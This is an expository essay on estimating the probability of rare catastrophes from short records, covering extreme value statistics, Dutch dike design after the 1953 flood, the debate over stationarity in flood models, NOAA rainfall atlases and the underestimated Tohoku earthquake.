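# Estimating rare catastrophes from limited records, from floods to AI

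## How a record becomes an estimate of a rare disaster

Estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe usually means estimating the probability of something larger than anything on record. The builders of a sea wall must choose its height before the worst storm of its lifetime arrives. Regulators of nuclear plants, insurers and, more recently, developers of AI systems must also act now, though they have seldom or never seen the event that matters most to them. The usual method is to fit a probability distribution to the smaller or older events on record and use the fitted curve to estimate the chance of a larger one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with this step, dates from the early twentieth century, as does the debate over how far to trust such estimates.

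*An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) gives the simple example of a sea wall that has to stand for 100 years at a place with only ten years of sea-level measurements. Suppose the town will accept a one-in-ten chance that the sea tops the wall at some time in those 100 years. If the years are independent, the yearly chance can be no higher than about 1 in 950. So ten years of data have to support an estimate of the sea level reached, on average, once in about 950 years.

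### Return periods and empty records

The exceedance probability of a given size is the chance that an event at least that large occurs in a given period, usually a year. The return period is one divided by the yearly exceedance probability, so a flood with a 1% chance each year is a 100-year flood. Despite the name, 100-year floods do not occur on a schedule. There is a 37% chance that a century will pass without one, and someone who lives for 30 years at the edge of the area it would cover has a 26% chance of being flooded at least once.

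Return periods also assume that a process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time; otherwise it is non-stationary. Coles examines the highest sea level of each year at Port Pirie in South Australia from 1923 to 1987. He finds no strong evidence that the pattern changed over those years, but a "1,000-year level" estimated from them is meaningful only if the same conditions last, and nobody can be sure what the climate will be over the next thousand years. He prefers to describe levels as having a low probability in a given year under current conditions. Smith and Weissman's draft textbook, *Extreme Values*, likewise defines the N-year value as the one with a yearly probability of 1/N.

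The easiest record to analyze is one with no disasters. Suppose a kind of disaster has not happened in 100 years. If its yearly chance is p, and the years are independent, the chance of 100 years without one is (1 − p) to the power 100. This equals 5% when p is 2.95% and is lower for any larger p, so statisticians take 2.95% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. More generally, the upper limit after n trials without a disaster is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three.

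A century without a disaster, then, is compatible with a disaster that comes about every 34 years. It is also compatible with one that never comes, since the rule gives only an upper limit on the yearly chance, not an estimate of it. That limit falls slowly as the record grows. Showing by observation alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster, and the process would have to stay stationary throughout.

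### Fitting the tail

The rule of three uses only the fact that the big event did not happen. Most records also contain moderate floods and storms, and if some law relates the frequency of moderate events to that of great ones, an analyst can learn much more from the record.

There is such a law, under conditions. Two papers of the 1970s are its usual sources: Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*. Choose a high threshold u, discard every observation below it, and look at the excess y by which each remaining observation X passes the threshold. For high enough u, the chance that the excess is larger than y is approximately

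P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, sets how fast the tail falls away. This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The result is a cousin of the central limit theorem. Averages of many observations tend toward the normal curve whatever the observations are like individually, and excesses over a high threshold tend toward this one family.

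Coles states the theorem for independent observations that share a common distribution. The maximum of a sample from that distribution, suitably rescaled, must also converge to a limiting distribution as the sample grows. Smith and Weissman note that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and according to Pickands all common continuous distributions satisfy it. The requirements that are harder to meet are independence, a common distribution, and a threshold high enough for the approximation to hold.

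The estimate then depends mostly on ξ, which sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a hard maximum at u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, meaning that it falls off more slowly than an exponential. For large x, the chance of exceeding x then falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α = 1/ξ is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less. Smith and Weissman give an example of a heavy tail from insurance, a record of 393 claims by an oil company over 15 years. The largest claim made up 26% of the total, and the ten largest made up 55%.

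Coles works through an example with 48 years of daily rainfall, or 17,531 days. He sets the threshold at 30 millimetres, which leaves 152 days above it, and estimates σ at 7.44 and ξ at 0.184. To find the 100-year level, he multiplies the chance that a day passes the threshold (152/17,531) by the chance that a day above the threshold also exceeds the level. He sets the product equal to one day in 36,500 and solves for the level, which is 106 millimetres. The standard symmetric 95% interval runs from 66 to 147 millimetres, but Coles points out that the lower limit cannot be right, because six days in the record had more rain than that. A method that allows an asymmetric interval gives 82 to 186 millimetres. Even for this mild extrapolation, from 48 years to 100, the upper limit is about 75% above the estimate.

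The error grows with heavier tails and with extrapolation further beyond the record. The most common way to estimate ξ, the Hill estimator, averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest observations to the threshold. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the estimator's variance is roughly ξ²/k, so the standard error of the tail exponent α = 1/ξ is about α/√k.

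With 40 exceedances and an estimated α of 2, the standard error is 2/√40, or 0.32, and the 95% interval for α runs from 1.38 to 2.62. If α is 2, an event that passes the threshold has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 100 times the threshold. At the two ends of the interval, the chance is about 1 in 580 and about 1 in 170,000, a 300-fold range. With 400 exceedances, the range would still be sixfold. Both ranges assume that the rest of the analysis is correct, including the assumption that one power law holds for all sizes above the threshold.

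Choosing the wrong form of distribution can cause a larger error. Ahn and colleagues describe a data set with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A normal curve fitted to the data gives a chance of about 4 in a million that a value will exceed 16.3. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a chance about 1,000 times higher.

The theorem supports this choice of form only in the limit of ever-higher thresholds, which no real threshold reaches. Raising the threshold makes the formula fit better but leaves fewer data. Ahn and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy, using simulated data with known probabilities. Plain counting, which divides the number of exceedances by the number of observations, needs about 480/p observations to come within 10% of a true probability p at 95% confidence. For probabilities of around one in a million and above, their generalized Pareto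 fit needed more observations than counting, though a fitted tail should need far fewer. This was true even when the data followed a generalized Pareto distribution. When the data only approached that form, even a billion observations did not bring the fitted estimate within 10%.

That is a severe result, but 10% is a strict standard, and a dike designer might be content to know the chance within a factor of two. Counting is still impractical for floods, because 10% accuracy would take 48,000 years of records for a flood with a yearly chance of 1%. The simulations do show that a method with good theoretical support can still give an imprecise answer.

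### Acting as if the estimate were right

A planner whose estimate has this much error in it can follow a simple policy, which is to ignore the error. Certainty-equivalent planning means estimating a model from data and then choosing the plan that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Under some conditions, no other policy does better. Two economists worked out these conditions, Herbert Simon in a 1956 paper on dynamic programming with a quadratic criterion and Henri Theil in a 1957 note.

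A planner picks a setting a, a random outcome x follows, and the loss is (x − a)². The expected loss is then the variance of x plus the square of the gap between a and the mean of x. The planner cannot change the variance, so the best a is the mean. Nothing else about the distribution, including its tail, affects the choice. Simon and Theil showed that the same holds for a series of decisions if the system is linear (each action shifts the later state in proportion to its size), the loss is quadratic, and the random disturbances are additive and do not depend on what the planner does. The result does not hold in general if the coefficients of the system, such as how strongly an action works, are also uncertain.

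Catastrophes do not meet these conditions. A quadratic loss treats a wall one metre too high as just as bad as a wall one metre too low. A dike holds until it breaches, rather than responding in proportion to the water. If the tail exponent α is 2 or less, the variance is not finite, so the expected quadratic loss is infinite for every plan. In the example above, the interval for α ran from 1.38 to 2.62, so the planner cannot tell from 40 exceedances whether the variance is finite.

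The same example shows how ignoring the error can understate the risk. With α set at 2, the chance of reaching 100 times the threshold is 1 in 10,000. If the planner instead treats α as uncertain, normally distributed around 2 with a standard error of 0.32, and averages the chance over that distribution, the result is about 1 in 3,500. This is nearly three times as high because values of α below 2 raise the chance by much more than values above 2 lower it. Statisticians call the distribution of the next event after this averaging the predictive distribution. The alternative to averaging is robust planning, which looks for a plan that does acceptably under many models because no single model can be trusted.

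### Three ways a record misleads

So far the problem has been that the record is too short. More years, or more exceedances, would narrow the interval, and the analyst can at least compute its width. The interval does not reflect two other kinds of problems.

An estimate can be wrong because the process has changed since the record began. On 30 June 2021, in a heatwave over western North America, the temperature in Kelowna, British Columbia, reached 44.6°C. Smith and Weissman took the hottest day of each year there from 1984 to 2020 and fitted the distribution that extreme value theory prescribes for yearly maxima, which has the same shape parameter, ξ, as the generalized Pareto form. The estimated ξ was −0.42, clearly below zero, which implies a hard maximum. That maximum was 39.8°C, so the fitted distribution gave the 2021 temperature a probability of zero.

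They then let the distribution shift with global temperature, and the maximum for 2021 rose to 41.6°C. When they used the average summer temperature of the surrounding region instead, the maximum rose to 44.5°C, still a tenth of a degree below the temperature reached. They got a usable probability, about 1 in 300 for that year, only after they averaged over the uncertainty in the parameters. Nobody could have made this estimate in 2020, because it relies on the regional average for the summer of 2021, which the heatwave itself helped to raise. Kelowna also shows how hard it can be to tell why an estimate failed. The climate had warmed, but the record was also only 37 years long, and the averaging step addresses the short record, not the warming.

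The remaining problem is that a kind of event is missing from the record altogether. Electricity grid operators, for example, worry about cascades, in which one failure sets off others until a region loses power. A log of single-line failures can be long and stationary yet contain no cascade. The bootstrap, a common tool for small samples, repeatedly draws new samples from the observed values to show how much an estimate varies. Tindemans and Strbac (2013) observe in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples* that the bootstrap cannot reveal a feature of the distribution that is absent from the sample.

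Their own method sets aside a share of the probability that may lie anywhere within a permitted range. In its simplest setting, with 100 observations, the share averages 1 in 101. This reflects the limits of the record better than the bootstrap does, but the analyst still has to specify the quantity being estimated and the limits of its range. The method therefore needs an event space, which is the set of possible outcomes to which an analysis assigns probabilities, and it gives no share to an outcome that nobody thought to include.

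An event can be a surprise because the fitted model gave it negligible probability or because the model's event space did not include it. The heat in Kelowna was the first kind of surprise, because the event space included high temperatures but the first fit gave negligible probability to one that high.

### For and against fitting

The best defence of fitting a distribution to the record is that a town building a flood wall has to choose a height anyway. A town that refuses to fit one still accepts some chance of a flood, but never states what that chance is. Coles grants that extrapolating to unseen levels takes a leap of faith, and that this objection has no simple answer. He still thinks it better to extrapolate with a method that has a rationale, and he knows of no more credible alternative.

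A fitted model's assumptions can also be checked. If the generalized Pareto form holds above one threshold, it should hold above every higher one with the same ξ, so another analyst can raise the threshold and see whether the estimate changes. Plots of the observed extremes against the fitted ones show where the model fits badly. Coles fits a model without a trend to the highest sea levels at Venice, and the plots indicate a fundamental lack of fit. Smith and Weissman analyze the ten highest levels there in nearly every year from 1931 to 1981 and allow for a trend. They find that the extremes rose by 4.7 centimetres a decade, with a standard error of 0.33, and that the model with the trend is better beyond any reasonable doubt.

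Independence can be tested in the same way. Coles plots the 37 largest daily moves in about five years of the Dow Jones share index and finds that they cluster in time, which casts doubt on the simple model. A bad fit to the extremes already seen is a strong reason to distrust the extrapolation, but a good fit is a weaker reason to trust it, because these checks cover only the range of the data.

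The opposing view is that some surprise is intrinsic, so no amount of fitting will remove it. Its oldest source is the American economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. In *WARNING*, an essay on the failure of financial models in the crisis of 2007–2009, Lo and Mueller (2010) summarize his distinction by defining risk as randomness that probability and statistics can capture in full, and uncertainty as all other randomness. If catastrophes involve uncertainty in this sense, a fitted tail still produces an estimate, but not one that describes them.

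Lo and Mueller think a clean split between risk and uncertainty is too crude. They distinguish uncertainty that enough data and computing power would turn into risk, uncertainty that can be only partly quantified, and uncertainty that cannot be reduced at all. They place most of economics in the middle category and argue that its models fail when people apply methods meant for one kind of uncertainty to another. This criticism concerns how people use models, and it leaves a good deal of room for fitting them to data.

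The English economist George Shackle, who wrote mainly in the 1940s to 1960s, went further and objected to the use of probability itself. Probabilities have to sum to one over a complete list of outcomes, and he argued that nobody has such a list for the decisions that matter most. He proposed to grade each outcome by its potential surprise, meaning how surprised a person would expect to feel if it happened. An outcome gets a grade of zero if the person sees no obstacle to it, and any number of rival outcomes can have a grade of zero together. Someone who thinks of a new possibility can therefore add it without changing the old grades, whereas with probabilities they would have to take some weight away from the old outcomes. However, the grades do not yield an expected loss, so a planner cannot simply weigh them against the cost of a higher wall.

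The best-known recent version is in Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007), which argues that in many fields a few extreme, unforeseen events account for most of what happens, and that people explain them afterwards as though they had been predictable. Taleb's example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days and then kills. On day 1,000, the turkey could use the rule of three to put the daily chance of harm below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the daily chance is constant, which it never was, and the record does not include the farmer's plan.

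Taleb's other argument is that the method is circular. To know how many observations are enough, an analyst must know how heavy the tail is, which is what the observations were collected to find out. For example, the 40 exceedances leave open whether the variance is finite. A statistician could accept this and still defend the interval from 1 in 580 to 1 in 170,000 as an honest statement of ignorance, since a town can plan for the higher probability. Taleb objects that the interval assumes the next disaster will come from the same distribution as the 40 recorded events. Some models of complex systems even produce surprises internally, without an unusually large outside shock.

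## Dutch sea dikes and the dispute over stationary floods

On 1 February 1953 a storm drove the North Sea into the southwestern Netherlands. The dikes broke in 67 places, the water covered more than 150,000 hectares, and over 1,800 people died. The economic loss was about 10% of gross domestic product, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. The government appointed a committee of hydraulic engineers, the Delta Commission, to prevent another such disaster. In October the head of the Hydraulic Laboratory in Delft asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be.

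The mathematicians had a provisional answer by December, and Van Dantzig gave the full argument in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood seen there. This rule gives no protection against a record flood, and the 1953 flood was far higher than any other known flood in the country's history.

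### The tides at Hook of Holland

An engineer named P. J. Wemelsfelder had already tried something better. In 1939 he plotted how often high tides at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, passed each height in the 50 years from 1888 to 1937. On logarithmic paper the points lay close to a straight line, which means that the chance p(h) of the sea exceeding height h in a given year falls exponentially:

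p(h) = c·e^(−αh)

This is the generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 0, which is not heavy but has no maximum either.

The highest floods tended to lie above the line. Van Dantzig suspected that a different type of storm had caused them, and his colleagues refitted the line to a group of storms that had followed similar paths. The extra height that halves the chance of a flood then rose from 21 to 25 centimetres. Over two metres of extra height, that difference makes a flood almost three times as likely.

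The line he adopted is h = 2.03 − 0.75 log p, with h in metres and the logarithm to base 10. The chance halves with every extra 23 centimetres of height, slightly less than the 25 given above, so α is about 3 per metre. By this formula, the sea passes 3.3 metres about once in 50 years, the length of Wemelsfelder's record, and 5.0 metres once in 10,000 years.

Van Dantzig admitted that nobody had grounds to assume the line would hold in the long run. Friction might make very high floods rarer than the line implies, while the outlying storms suggested they could be more common. He used the line because there was no reliable data from before 1888 and he had found nothing better. A lognormal curve fitted badly. A Gumbel distribution, which is the ξ = 0 distribution for yearly maxima, used less data and did no better.

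### The best height for a dike

Suppose the present dikes fail when the sea passes a certain height, which happens in a given year with probability p0. Raising them by X metres multiplies that probability by e^(−αX). Van Dantzig assumes that a flood destroys everything behind the dike, with a total value of V, and that a lower sea does no damage. The expected loss in any one year is then p0·V·e^(−αX). At a yearly discount rate δ, a loss of one guilder every year has a present value of 1/δ. Building costs a fixed sum I0 plus k for each metre, so the total cost is

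C(X) = I0 + kX + (p0·V/δ)·e^(−αX)

The first part rises with X and the last part falls. The total is lowest where one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves in expected damage. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = (α·p0·V/δ)·e^(−αX), and therefore

X = (1/α)·ln(α·p0·V/(δk))

Van Dantzig's cautious values were 10 billion guilders for V, 42 million guilders per metre for k, 0.0038 for p0 at a height of 4.25 metres, 2.6 for α, and 2% for the discount rate after subtracting economic growth. With these values, the ratio inside the logarithm is about 118, and X is 1.83 metres. The dike should therefore be 6.08 metres high, a height the sea would exceed about once in 31,000 years.

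Because of the logarithm, even large errors in V, k or δ change the height only a little. Doubling V adds 27 centimetres. When Van Dantzig tried to include the value of human lives, any sum per life that seemed acceptable made a barely perceptible difference, and he saw no sense in raising the dikes by a centimetre on that account. He doubled V to cover lives and other things without a market price, but wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose such a factor. The slope α matters more, because it also appears outside the logarithm. If α is 3.3 instead of 2.6, the best X falls by 32 centimetres.

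The Delta Commission's work led to standards expressed as exceedance probabilities, which Dutch law adopted in 1996. Dikes around the most densely populated areas of the west, including Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, had to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. Along the upper Rhine and Meuse, the chance was 1 in 1,250. The standard for the west corresponded to a return period of 10,000 years, 200 times the length of Wemelsfelder's record.

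Since 2017, the law has limited the chance of flooding for each stretch of dike, including floods caused by a dike sliding or leaking before the water reaches the top. By 2050, the yearly chance of dying in a flood should be no more than 1 in 100,000 for anyone living behind a dike. Stretches that protect many people or a lot of property have stricter limits.

Economists later found a mistake in van Dantzig's treatment of growth. At the best dike height, the remaining chance of a flood is δk/(αV), where V is the wealth behind the dike, so it should fall as V grows. Van Dantzig let V grow, but his plan for later dike work only restored the original probability. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, noted that planners still used the formula with a fixed probability, and called the solution "both incomplete and wrong". *From optimal to practical safety standards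 for dike-ring areas* (2009) explains that under some conditions it is better to keep the expected yearly loss within fixed bounds, which requires the flood probability to fall as wealth grows. If wealth grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and the permitted probability should halve in the same time.

### Treating the slope as known

Because his estimates were uncertain, Van Dantzig looked for a dike height that would be safe under the worst values that specialists considered realistic, a form of robust planning. The height came to 6.73 metres with every constant at its worst value and an allowance for sinking land. He thought this combination too pessimistic and judged that about 6.00 metres was safe enough.

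Suppose a certainty-equivalent planner instead estimates α at 3 per metre, for which the formula recommends an X of 2 metres. If α really is 3, the new dike multiplies the chance of a flood by e^(−6), or 0.0025. If α is equally likely to be 2 or 4, its average is still 3, but the expected factor is the average of e^(−4) (0.0183) and e^(−8) (0.0003), which is 0.0093, almost four times as high.

If 2 metres is the best height when α is exactly 3, the best height when α may be 2 or 4 is 2.46 metres. The extra 46 centimetres cost 0.46k, where k is the price per metre, and lower the expected losses by 0.76k. Ignoring the uncertainty about α therefore raises the expected total cost by 0.30k, or about 13 million guilders at van Dantzig's value of k.

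The gap widens as the planner extrapolates further. If α is equally likely to lie a distance s above or below its average, the expected factor exceeds the certainty-equivalent one by cosh(sX). For an s of 1, the ratio is 3.8 at 2 metres and 27 at 4 metres, because almost all of the remaining risk then comes from the possibility that α is 2. (Averaging over a continuous range of slopes can even turn an exponential tail into a heavy one, a problem that comes up again with climate sensitivity.)

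A spread from 2 to 4 is wide, however, since the halving heights in van Dantzig's paper correspond to values of α from about 2.7 to 3.3. If α were equally likely to be 2.7 or 3.3, the chance of a flood at 2 metres would be only 19% higher than if α were 3. Sampling error in the slope was therefore a fairly small part of the uncertainty at Hook of Holland. The chance that the worst storms follow a different line and the chance that the line moves over time were both larger parts.

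### Models that change with time

Van Dantzig knew that the line would move. The Netherlands had been sinking for about 9,000 years, the sea was rising, and the crowns of the dikes were settling. He put the combined rate at 0.7 metres a century but called the number very uncertain. If η is this rate, the chance of a flood after τ centuries is p0·e^(−αX + αητ). With an α of 3, this chance rises eightfold in a century. He proposed raising the dikes again at fixed intervals.

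In this model the distribution keeps its shape and shifts at a steady rate, and a planner can measure much of that rate without waiting for floods. The effect of climate change on rivers and rainfall is harder to estimate. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) pointed out that engineers throughout the developed world had designed water systems on the assumption that nature fluctuates within an "unchanging envelope of variability". They argued that planners should abandon this assumption because human-caused climate change had made it false. At the time, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure.

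One alternative is a non-stationary extreme value model, in which the parameters of the distribution follow time, or something that changes over time. For the largest flood or rainfall M in year t, a common form is

P(M ≤ x in year t) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ_t)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}, with μ_t = μ0 + μ1·c_t

Here c_t can be the calendar year or the global mean temperature, and μ1 is how far the whole distribution shifts when c_t rises by one unit. The analyst chooses the values of μ0, μ1, σ and ξ that make the observed maxima most probable, using each year's own distribution for that year's maximum. If μ1 is zero, the model is stationary. Analysts can also let the scale σ vary, usually by modelling its logarithm so that σ stays positive. Most keep ξ constant, because it is hard to estimate from a short record even when the other parameters are constant.

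If c_t is the calendar year, the model extends the past trend into the future, whatever caused it. Using temperature instead gives the model a physical basis, as in the fits to the Kelowna heat, but a designer who applies it to 2080 needs a temperature forecast for that year.

Return periods also become hard to interpret, since the "100-year level" changes every year. A designer can instead use the chance of at least one failure during the structure's lifetime, which is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), where p_t is the chance of failure in year t. With a constant yearly chance of 1%, the chance of failure over 50 years is 39%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and grows at the rate implied by van Dantzig's sinking land, it is 59%.

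### The case for keeping stationary models

Several hydrologists objected to the claim that stationarity was dead. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, point out that the state of a stationary process can still change a great deal, so a run of large floods, or even a changing climate, does not prove that a process is non-stationary. They call a process non-stationary only when its statistics follow a deterministic function of time that analysts can derive from logic, mathematics or physics and check against data. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, turn this into a simple test of whether anyone can predict the change in deterministic terms.

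Their main example is a normal distribution whose mean varies at random. If the mean has a standard deviation of σ_Z and the values vary around it with a standard deviation of σ_X, the result is a wider but stationary normal distribution, with a standard deviation of √(σ_X² + σ_Z²). An unpredictable change in flood risk should therefore be modelled by widening the distribution, not by adding a trend, because a trend assumes that planners can predict the change.

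Montanari and Koutsoyiannis also object on practical grounds that a trend adds parameters to the model, and each parameter adds error. If the trend is right, the model has less bias but more variance, and the planner has to decide whether that is an improvement. If the trend comes from an unreliable climate projection, both bias and variance can increase. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis accept non-stationary models where good information exists, such as records of how much of a river basin has been urbanized.

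Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, tested the objection on three American rivers that earlier publications had used as examples: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They added confidence intervals to the published estimates and examined how much the results depended on the choice of model. They found that a model with a trend could be no more credible or accurate in predicting extremes if the form of the trend came only from fitting the record. The wrong form could easily give physically inconsistent results. When the record is the only basis for the trend, they recommend a stationary model with a confidence interval that accounts for long runs of wet and dry years.

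Suppose a planner has 50 independent yearly maxima with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and needs to forecast the average yearly maximum 50 years after the record ends. A straight trend fitted to the record has a standard error of 2.9 millimetres a year. The forecast year is 75 years from the middle of the record, so the forecast has a standard error of about 22 centimetres. Ignoring the trend reduces the sampling error to 4 centimetres but also puts the forecast off by 75 times the true yearly trend.

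Forecasts with and without a fitted trend are equally accurate when the true trend equals the standard error of its estimate, 2.9 millimetres a year. If the sea rises by 1 millimetre a year, the typical error is 9 centimetres without a fitted trend and 22 with one, so the critics are right. If it rises by 4.4 millimetres a year, leaving out the trend makes the forecast 33 centimetres too low, so fitting it is better. But a standard test at the 5% level would fail to detect a trend of that size about two times in three. A planner who includes a trend only if it is statistically significant will therefore often leave out one that would have improved the forecast.

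Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of ‘Stationarity is Dead’*, base much of their reply on this kind of missed trend. They agree that non-stationary models add variance, and that long runs of wet and dry years make it extremely hard to reject stationarity from river records alone. But thermodynamics implies that a warmer atmosphere changes the water cycle, so they argue that planners already have reason to expect a trend and should estimate it by combining climate theory, models, measurements and expert opinion, rather than from river records alone. In the calculation above, this outside evidence would reduce the error in the slope and lower the break-even point.

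Some critics suggest keeping a stationary model but allowing for more uncertainty in the future. Milly and colleagues answer that such a model is non-stationary, because its distribution is wider for the future than for the past and so changes over time.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept a trend with a known physical cause, such as van Dantzig's sinking land, and both reject a design that relies on climate projections alone. They disagree about whether present climate models are good enough to improve on the record. The critics have a strong point here, since Milly and colleagues themselves call the models uncertain and insufficiently tested for this purpose, and say that nobody has found a replacement for stationarity. But a trend model's extra variance is a poor reason to return to a narrow stationary estimate. When the chance of a flood falls exponentially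 with height, uncertainty about the future level raises the expected loss, as it did with α, and so justifies a higher dike.

### Rainfall estimates and Atlas 15

Most engineers who size storm drains in the United States look up a rainfall depth in an atlas from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) rather than choosing between these models themselves. The current standard, Atlas 14, assumes stationarity. NOAA updates it region by region, and each update can change the estimates considerably.

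The 2018 update for Texas raised the benchmark rainfalls west of San Antonio by 30 to 40%. KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026) reported that rain there still exceeded the new 1,000-year level in both 2025 and 2026. Matthew Berg, a flood risk scientist in Houston, told the station that the models seemed to underestimate the risk, partly because historical accounts suggest it had always been higher and partly because the climate is changing.

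Two such storms are only weak evidence of an error in the atlas. Among 1,000 places with independent weather, an average of one a year would pass its 1,000-year level, and people hear about the places where it happens. But these storms fell in the same part of Texas, where the estimates had already gone up sharply, so it is reasonable to suspect an error. The storms alone cannot show whether the old estimates were too low from the start or became too low as the air warmed.

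NOAA designed the next edition, Atlas 15, to deal with both problems, and describes the change of method as a shift from a stationary to a non-stationary assumption. It plans estimates for the whole country, for storms lasting from 5 minutes to 60 days and for yearly chances down to 0.1%. Volume 1 is to give present-day estimates that allow for trends in the historical observations. For Volume 2, NOAA plans to multiply those estimates by the relative change in heavy rain from climate models, adjusted to local scale, to give projections up to 2100. A pilot for Montana in September 2024 contained both volumes and gave 90% confidence intervals around the estimates.

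The Daily Herald reported in 2025 that work on the second volume, which covers climate projections, had been on hold for months after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review. But the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the same year, describes a pause in contracts of about a month and says that NOAA had confirmed both volumes. Slides by NOAA (2025) say that "at this time" the full release will contain one volume, with present-day estimates from historical data and a non-stationary method. NOAA's information page still described two volumes in early 2026.

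The release has also been delayed. NOAA had planned to publish preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states at the beginning of 2026, but in mid-August Sommer (2026), in *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps*, reported that they were expected by September. A 60-day public review must precede the final estimates, and Atlas 14 remains the national standard until NOAA publishes them. NOAA was still extending Atlas 14 in May, when its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) listed a new volume for the East Coast among its current projects.

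If NOAA publishes only present-day estimates, engineers will have a better figure for the year of publication, but they would have to add their own allowance for later change, because a storm drain may last 50 years or more. Designers in England already estimate a flood from past data and then raise it by a percentage that the Environment Agency publishes for each region and future period.

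## The 2011 Tohoku earthquake and the record of reactor accidents

Van Dantzig extended a straight line from common high tides to very rare ones, and he had little besides the tide records to judge where the line might bend. Seismologists extend a similar line from small earthquakes to great ones, but they can also use the motion of the Earth's plates to judge where it ends. That motion determines the total slip that earthquakes along a plate boundary must produce, and satellites can measure it without waiting for a great earthquake.

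### How large an earthquake can get

The line is the Gutenberg–Richter law, which the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described in the 1940s. If N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region, then

log10 N = a − bM

The constant a reflects how active the region is. The slope b is usually close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

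Earthquakes also become about 32 times larger with each step in magnitude, if size is measured by seismic moment. Seismic moment is the stiffness of the rock times the area of fault that slips times the distance it slips. In terms of moment, the law is therefore a power law with a tail exponent of 2b/3, or roughly 0.65. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a real fault, so the line has to bend downward somewhere. Seismologists describe the bend with either a maximum magnitude, above which there are no earthquakes, or a corner magnitude, above which earthquakes quickly become much rarer than the straight line implies.

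A catalog of recorded earthquakes gives a good estimate of the slope but a poor one of the bend. In *Tohoku earthquake*, Kagan and Jackson (2011) analyzed the 425 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more between Japan and Kamchatka from 1977 to 2010. They estimated the tail exponent, which sets the slope, at 0.61, with an error of about 0.04. Their best estimate of the corner magnitude, where the bend occurs, was 8.7, with a lower limit of about 8.2 at 95% confidence and no upper limit.

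The area off Tohoku, the northeastern part of Japan's main island, shows why. It had 109 of these earthquakes in 34 years, with a tail exponent of 0.64. Extending the straight line gives an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more about once in 370 years. At that rate, there is a 91% chance that 34 years will pass without one, compared with 100% if magnitude 9 is impossible. A 34-year catalog without one is therefore almost no evidence about whether such earthquakes can happen.

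Japan's official hazard map nevertheless gave the area a maximum magnitude of about 7.7. Most other estimates for the region before 2011 were between 7 and 8.5. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 (9.0 according to the Japanese government's Investigation Committee) struck there. A magnitude 9.1 earthquake has more than 100 times the seismic moment of a magnitude 7.7. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people and caused more than $300 billion in damage.

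Kagan and Jackson attribute the low estimates to a habit of dividing a fault into segments and assuming that the largest possible earthquake would break only one segment or match the largest on record. Seismologists also believed that only young, fast-moving plates produced giant earthquakes. Goldfinger et al. (2013) point out that experts had not thought either Sumatra or Tohoku capable of much more than magnitude 8.4 before the recent giant earthquakes there. The sinking edge of the plate was old in both places, at 50 to 130 million years.

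### The evidence from plate motion

The Pacific plate slides under Tohoku at about 8 centimetres a year. Some of this motion may happen smoothly, but the rest builds up strain that earthquakes must eventually release. The moment they have to release each year is

supply = χ·μ·W·L·v

where v is the speed of the plate, L and W are the length and width of the fault zone, μ is the stiffness of the rock, and χ is the coupling, or the share of the motion that earthquakes take up.

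The Gutenberg–Richter law gives the other side of the balance. Suppose n earthquakes a year exceed some small moment m, the tail exponent is α, and the largest possible moment is M_max. On average, they release

release = n·[α/(1 − α)]·m^α·M_max^(1−α)

a year. Because α is below 1, the total keeps growing with M_max, and a few giant earthquakes account for most of it. Setting the release equal to the supply and solving for M_max gives the largest earthquake that plate motion requires.

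From 1977 to 2010, earthquakes in the Tohoku area released only 18% of the supply, even after Kagan and Jackson assumed that half of the plate motion was smooth. With their figures, supply and release balance if the line stops abruptly at a magnitude of about 9.1. They used a line that tapers off instead and calculated a corner magnitude of 9.26, with a standard error of 0.29.

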